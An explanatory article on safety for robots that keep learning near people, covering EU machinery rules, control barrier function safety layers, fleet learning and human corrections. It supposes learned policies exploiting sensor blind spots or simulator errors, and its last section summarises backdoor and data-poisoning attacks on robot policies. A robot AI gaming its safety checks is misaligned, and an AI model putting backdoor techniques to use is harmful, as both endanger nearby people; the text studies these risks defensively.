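None of these methods requires a robot to learn, but in principle they can also be used with a learned policy, because a limit on force or distance applies no matter how the robot chose its movement. A policy that learned to save time by moving faster past people would still have to keep its distance. However, the limits depend on working equipment, and a robot with worn brakes or a faulty sensor could exceed them without any change in its policy.

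The standard doesn't apply to every robot near people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part for robot manufacturers, covers industrial settings and excludes medical robots, household products and service robots in places open to the public. The part on complete installations excludes places where ISO (2025) expects the public or non-working adults to have access. A robot in a hospital canteen used by visitors would fall outside both parts, although its surroundings change more than those of most factory robots.

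### What EU machinery law says about learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, directly addresses learning. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers both consumer and workplace machines, with exceptions that include many household appliances.

The Regulation permits what it calls "self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't require any machine to learn. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also prevent potentially hazardous changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes itself during a learning phase. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

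This would probably allow the canteen robot to learn to hold new cups, but not to learn to ignore its sensors when it was running late. Cases between these two are harder, such as the robot learning a quicker route between tables. Its manufacturer would have to show that the new route couldn't endanger anyone, including people used to the old one.

The Regulation has stricter requirements for evaluation than for learning. The manufacturer must provide instructions on how often to inspect the machine for safety, which parts wear out and when to replace them. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or trigger a stop. For software that performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

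Stricter rules apply when a safety function uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. An example might be a camera system that detects people in the robot's path and keeps improving with use. According to the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises on the Regulation, an independent body must take part in assessing these systems. Manufacturers can assess a conventional person detector themselves if they fully apply official standards covering all the relevant requirements. They therefore have a good reason not to use learning in the parts that protect people, even if the rest of the robot learns.

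It is unclear which systems count as self-evolving because, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out, the Regulation gives no technical definition. A narrow reading that covers only systems that learn during use would leave out most machine-learning systems, which are frozen by then. Intertek favours a broader reading based on what a system can do, and not only on when it learns. On that reading, even a frozen person detector might need an independent assessment. The European Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question differently. In November 2026 only draft chapters of the guide existed, and IBF Solutions says these may change before official publication.

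The European Union also amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, through the same law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Machinery will no longer have to meet those rules directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says the change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, and that the existing safety requirements still apply in the meantime.

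Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that workers can be seriously injured or killed when AI that performs a safety function fails. How much protection workers lose, if any, depends on requirements that the Commission has not yet written. For more than 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers may have to follow the Regulation's general limits on self-evolving machines without the detailed AI requirements meant to accompany them.

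## How a robot can learn at work within fixed safety limits

A robot can keep learning near people more safely if the part that learns can't override the part that protects them. In this design, the learned policy proposes each movement, and a safety layer that doesn't learn changes any movement that would break a fixed limit. If the canteen robot learned a faster way to clear tables, its developer would have to test the new policy and restart its count of safe hours. But the limit on how close the arm may come to a diner would stay the same, and earlier tests of the safety layer would still be useful.

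### How the safety layer limits a movement

The safety layer has to slow the robot down before it gets too close to someone. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. If the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, the number can be the margin *h*, which is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5. The rule is

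rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

so the margin may fall no faster than *k* times its current size. According to *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a system that starts in a safe state and obeys this rule will stay safe.

Suppose *k* is 1 per second and the person is standing still. At a distance of 1.5 metres the margin is 1 metre, so the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metres a second. At 0.7 metres the limit is 0.2 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres the robot must stop. If the robot always approached as fast as the rule allowed, its margin after *t* seconds would be the starting margin times e^(−*kt*). A margin of 1 metre would shrink to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, but it would never reach zero.

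When the policy outputs a movement that breaks the rule, the safety layer replaces it with the closest permitted one. Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from someone, and the policy outputs a movement towards that person at 0.6 metres a second and sideways at 0.4. The safety layer cuts the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It doesn't change movements that already comply with the rule, so the robot can learn new ways to hold a cup without anyone redesigning the safety layer.

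The method is older than today's robot policies. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites a 2014 paper that applied it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front.

A safety layer can also prevent a robot from finishing its work. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that such a layer can create unwanted resting points, where the robot settles without reaching its goal. The canteen robot might get stuck in front of a customer standing between it and a dirty table, because its policy keeps directing it forward and the closest movement the layer allows is to stay still. The robot could learn to go round people without any change to the safety limit.

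### What the guarantee assumes

The rule requires knowing the distance between the person and the nearest part of the robot, including anything it is carrying. The simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot approaching as fast as the rule allows has to slow down at a rate of *k* times its speed. At 1 metre a second, with *k* set to 3 per second, that is 3 metres per second squared. The arm in the earlier braking example could do this with good brakes, which slow it at up to 3.3 metres per second squared, but not with worn ones, which reach only 2. With *k* set to 1 per second, either set of brakes would be enough. Engineers must therefore choose *k* for the worst brakes they are willing to accept, and add some distance for the time the robot takes to react.

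People also move. If someone walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the robot's own approach speed can be at most *kh* − *w*. When that number is negative, the robot has to back away:

| Distance | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | must stop |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | must retreat at 0.3 m/s |

If someone walked towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second from 1.5 metres away, the robot would have to retreat at 0.6 metres a second. An arm with a wall behind it couldn't do that for long. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of conflict in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. It arises when the safety rule requires something the motors can't deliver, which leaves the safety layer with no permitted action. For systems with fairly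 simple equations of motion, the paper gives ways to check in advance where this can't happen.

A robot that can't move away from a person can still stop, but it can't prevent the person from crossing the half-metre line. Its developer could promise only that the arm would be still before anyone reached it. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a safety layer for obstacles whose movement is uncertain, but any firm guarantee depends on assuming some limit on what the obstacle might do, and a child who suddenly runs at the robot may exceed that limit.

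### Learning from human takeovers

Within these limits, a robot can learn from people who correct it. An operator watches the robot work and takes control when it makes a mistake. The developer adds the correction to the training data, trains and tests a new version, and sends it to the robots.

Corrections begin in situations created by the robot's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely cover, and teach it what to do next. *π∗0.6* (2025), a web post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains that a small error, such as a slightly misplaced gripper, puts the robot in a situation that differs from its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger error.

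The company's researchers used corrections and practice to train two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes for a factory. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6*, each round of training had three steps:

1. The robots attempted the task. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers trained a second network to estimate, from any moment in an attempt, how long the robot still needed to succeed.
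3. They used these estimates to label each action as positive or negative, depending on how much it had helped, and trained the policy on all the actions with their labels. In use, they asked the policy for positive actions.

The second network helps trace a failure to its cause. For example, a bad grip on the espresso machine's filter handle may not cause a failure until the robot tries to fit the handle into the machine.

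This took a lot of human work. For espresso, the researchers collected 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. For the boxes, they collected 600 without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. People also had to reset the scene between attempts.

The final policies more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had not yet learned from its own attempts. They succeeded about 90 per cent of the time or more on everything except the varied laundry. Further practice also taught a robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it then did 97 per cent of the time. But after the first round of training on boxes, the robots completed fewer per hour than before, so a developer who released every new version automatically would have released a slower one.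 Only the second round brought a large improvement.

Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, but not injuries, near misses, contact forces or how close the arms came to people. Their reward subtracted a point for every time step, which encouraged the robots to work faster, and had no penalty for coming close to a person. A canteen robot trained this way might well learn to rush past diners, which is a strong reason to put the speed limit outside the policy.

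The researchers say they did the training in batches for convenience. They started each round from the original pre-trained model rather than the latest version, because they found this helped avoid drift. It should also make bad corrections easier to undo, because the original model never learned from them.

### Live learning on top of a frozen model

Physical Intelligence has also tried live learning. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze a large robot model and trained a small network to adjust its movements during the hardest few seconds of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the small network learns on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates a second. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and the robot completed the hardest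 parts of the tasks up to three times faster. Training used 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task. People still judged each attempt, stepped in when necessary and decided when the small network should take over.

The small network learns by minimising

−*Q*(*a*) + β‖*a* − *b*‖²

where *a* is the movement it chooses, *b* is the movement the frozen model proposed, *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward and β sets the price of departing from the proposal. This keeps most changes small. But it is a price and not a limit, so a large enough expected reward could still justify a movement very different from the original. The robot would need a separate safety layer to rule that out.

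The robot also learned, without being shown, to press and wiggle an Ethernet plug that didn't go in at the first attempt. This worked well, and half of its insertions were faster than any human demonstration. But pressing harder when something resists could injure a person's hand, so the robot would also need a fixed limit on force.

### Learning across a fleet

A single robot takes a long time to encounter rare problems. If something goes wrong once in 1,000 hours of operation, one robot working around the clock would encounter it about every six weeks, and a fleet of 96 would do so about every ten hours. Robots that share a policy can all learn from what happened to one of them.

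Several groups built such systems in 2026. In *SOP* (2026), robots continuously send in their experience and receive updated policies. The researchers found that correcting the current policy's actions helped substantially more than adding data recorded earlier. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. A single policy learned from the robots' successes, failures and occasional human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95 per cent. It usually needed only a few hours of real-world practice.

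The system trained the policy while the robots worked and periodically sent out a new version. These releases count as batch updates only if someone tests each version before sending it out.

The largest of these fleets had 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes how the robots first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, then mostly from one another. When a robot failed, software searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy on those more often. People no longer had to demonstrate the right movements, but they still marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

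The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. That is good evidence that the skill transfers to other robots, but 120 trials are far too few to measure rare injuries.

Shared learning can also help across companies. Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that adding data from Weave, a partner, to a model's initial training cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent and human interventions by half on full loads of laundry. However, if a shared policy learns a bad behaviour, that behaviour can spread to every robot that uses the policy. Having each robot learn separately would prevent this, but each would have less experience to learn from.

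A sensible compromise would be to share general skills across the fleet and keep local facts on each robot. Every canteen robot could use the same lesson about a new kind of cup, while each kept its own map of the tables. Measurements that affect safety, such as braking time, should certainly stay local, because a fleet average would understate the braking time of the robot with the worst brakes.

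### Practice in simulation and staged release

Simulation lets a robot practise situations that would be too dangerous with real people, such as someone stepping in front of a moving arm. But the robot's policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulator. If simulated cups never slipped, for instance, the robot could earn a high score by swinging them at full speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that learned simulators are useful for predicting risks and comparing candidate policies but can't replace physical measurements or independent safety mechanisms. It also recommends that researchers report human interventions and safety incidents along with success rates.

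After simulation, the developer could try the new policy on a robot in an empty room, then on a few supervised robots at work, and finally on the whole fleet. In the middle stage, ten robots working day and night would need twelve and a half days to log the 3,000 hours without a near miss that the earlier example required. The fleet methods can produce a new policy within hours, so careful testing could take far longer than the learning.

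The developer could shorten the trial by using more robots, but that would expose more people to an untested version. It would be better to collect several weeks of lessons into one update, unless the update fixed something dangerous.

### Harms that distance and force limits miss

A canteen robot could keep half a metre from everyone and still spill hot soup on a diner. It could leave broken glass on a chair, block a fire exit with a trolley, put a dirty cup back among the clean ones or give a meal containing nuts to someone with an allergy. Limits on distance and force don't cover any of these harms, because the danger comes from an object or from something that happens after the robot has moved away.

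Engineers can write more fixed rules for some of these dangers. For example, the robot could carry hot liquids only in closed containers and stay out of a marked area around the exit. But engineers can only write rules for dangers someone has thought of, and some dangers can't be detected by a simple measurement. Whether a meal is safe can depend on who will eat it, so the robot would need a person or another reliable system to check which diner the meal was for.

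Limits can also conflict with the job. A robot that must stay half a metre from everyone can't clear the plate in front of a seated diner, and a robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient. The developer could use a smaller distance with a lower speed, or limit force instead of distance. There will be commercial pressure to loosen the limits, and people should decide openly whether to loosen them rather than let the robot learn to make that decision.

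### Wrong sensor readings

The safety layer can only use the distance its sensors measure. Suppose a knocked camera makes everyone appear 0.3 metres further away than they are. When a person is 0.7 metres away, the robot measures 1 metre, and the safety layer lets it approach at 0.5 metres a second instead of 0.2. The robot could keep going until the real distance was only 0.2 metres. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, they can raise the minimum distance from 0.5 metres to 0.8. If the camera misses the person completely, no extra margin will help, so the robot needs a second kind of sensor that is unlikely to fail in the same way.

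Learning can make a sensor's weaknesses matter more. Suppose a robot's sensors can't detect people behind a certain pillar. The safety layer won't slow the robot for people there, so if the robot is rewarded for working faster, it may learn to go past the pillar more often. This could happen without anyone teaching the robot to avoid its safety layer, and its success rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

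A new policy might also rely on the safety layer more often. If the layer failed once in every 100,000 interventions and the old policy needed ten interventions a day, it would fail about once every 27 years on average. With a more aggressive policy that needed 1,000 a day, it would fail about every 100 days, making the robot much more dangerous even though the layer was just as reliable per intervention. Developers should therefore record how often the layer intervenes and treat a sharp rise as a reason to stop an update.

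### Bad corrections and dangerous successes

People who correct robots make mistakes too. Amin and colleagues labelled every human correction as positive in training. They say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. An operator in a hurry might steer the arm too close to a diner's face, and the robot would learn this as good behaviour. The developer could have a second person review corrections made near people, and could discard any during which the safety layer intervened.

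Even a good correction can teach the wrong lesson. Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the paper, describes this problem in image-recognition models in AI2050's *Community Perspective*. If someone tells a model that identifies birds to ignore the trees in the background, it may stop using the trees but develop a new misconception. Similarly, a robot told several times to slow down for people sitting by the same window might learn to slow down near windows rather than near people. The developer would have to test it around people in other places to find out which it had learned.

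Judging attempts only by their outcome causes another problem. The fleet of 96 robots learned by copying movements from successful attempts, and each attempt was marked as either a success or a failure. If one robot packed a phone correctly after narrowly missing someone's hand, an operator who considered only the phone would mark the attempt as a success. The whole fleet might then practise the movement that caused the near miss. Marking near misses as failures would easily fix this, but only if someone or something detected them.

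### Poisoned training data for robots

Attackers can plant backdoors in robot policies much as they can in language models. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which learn from recorded demonstrations. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor, tested in simulation and on physical robots, that makes a robot perform a long sequence of movements the attacker chose. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the attacker can alter the training data but knows nothing about the model. The backdoor makes the robot fail at its task, for example by dropping an object halfway through.

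*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack meant to control a robot's movements by poisoning only 1 per cent of the training data, while preserving the robot's ordinary performance. In a fleet of 96 robots that all contributed equally, a single robot would supply about 1 per cent of the data. Access to that robot wouldn't be enough to take over the fleet, because the attacker would also have to produce carefully designed examples and get them past the people who label the attempts. Still, the comparison suggests capping each site's contribution, as a chatbot company might cap each account's.

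A company can also inherit a backdoor from a model it didn't train. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns backdoors designed to survive later fine-tuning. Starting every round from the original model, as Amin and colleagues did, would not remove a backdoor already in that model. The risk of poisoned data will probably grow as more organisations train robots. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test programme that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

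A fixed safety layer is useful here because it can work without detecting the poisoned data. If a backdoor made the canteen robot swing its arm at someone, the layer would slow the arm just as it would after an ordinary error. It wouldn't stop the robot from dropping hot soup, and it would offer little protection if the layer's own person detector had learned from the same poisoned data. The developer should therefore keep the detector's training data separate from the fleet's and prevent the learning system from changing either the detector or the limits.
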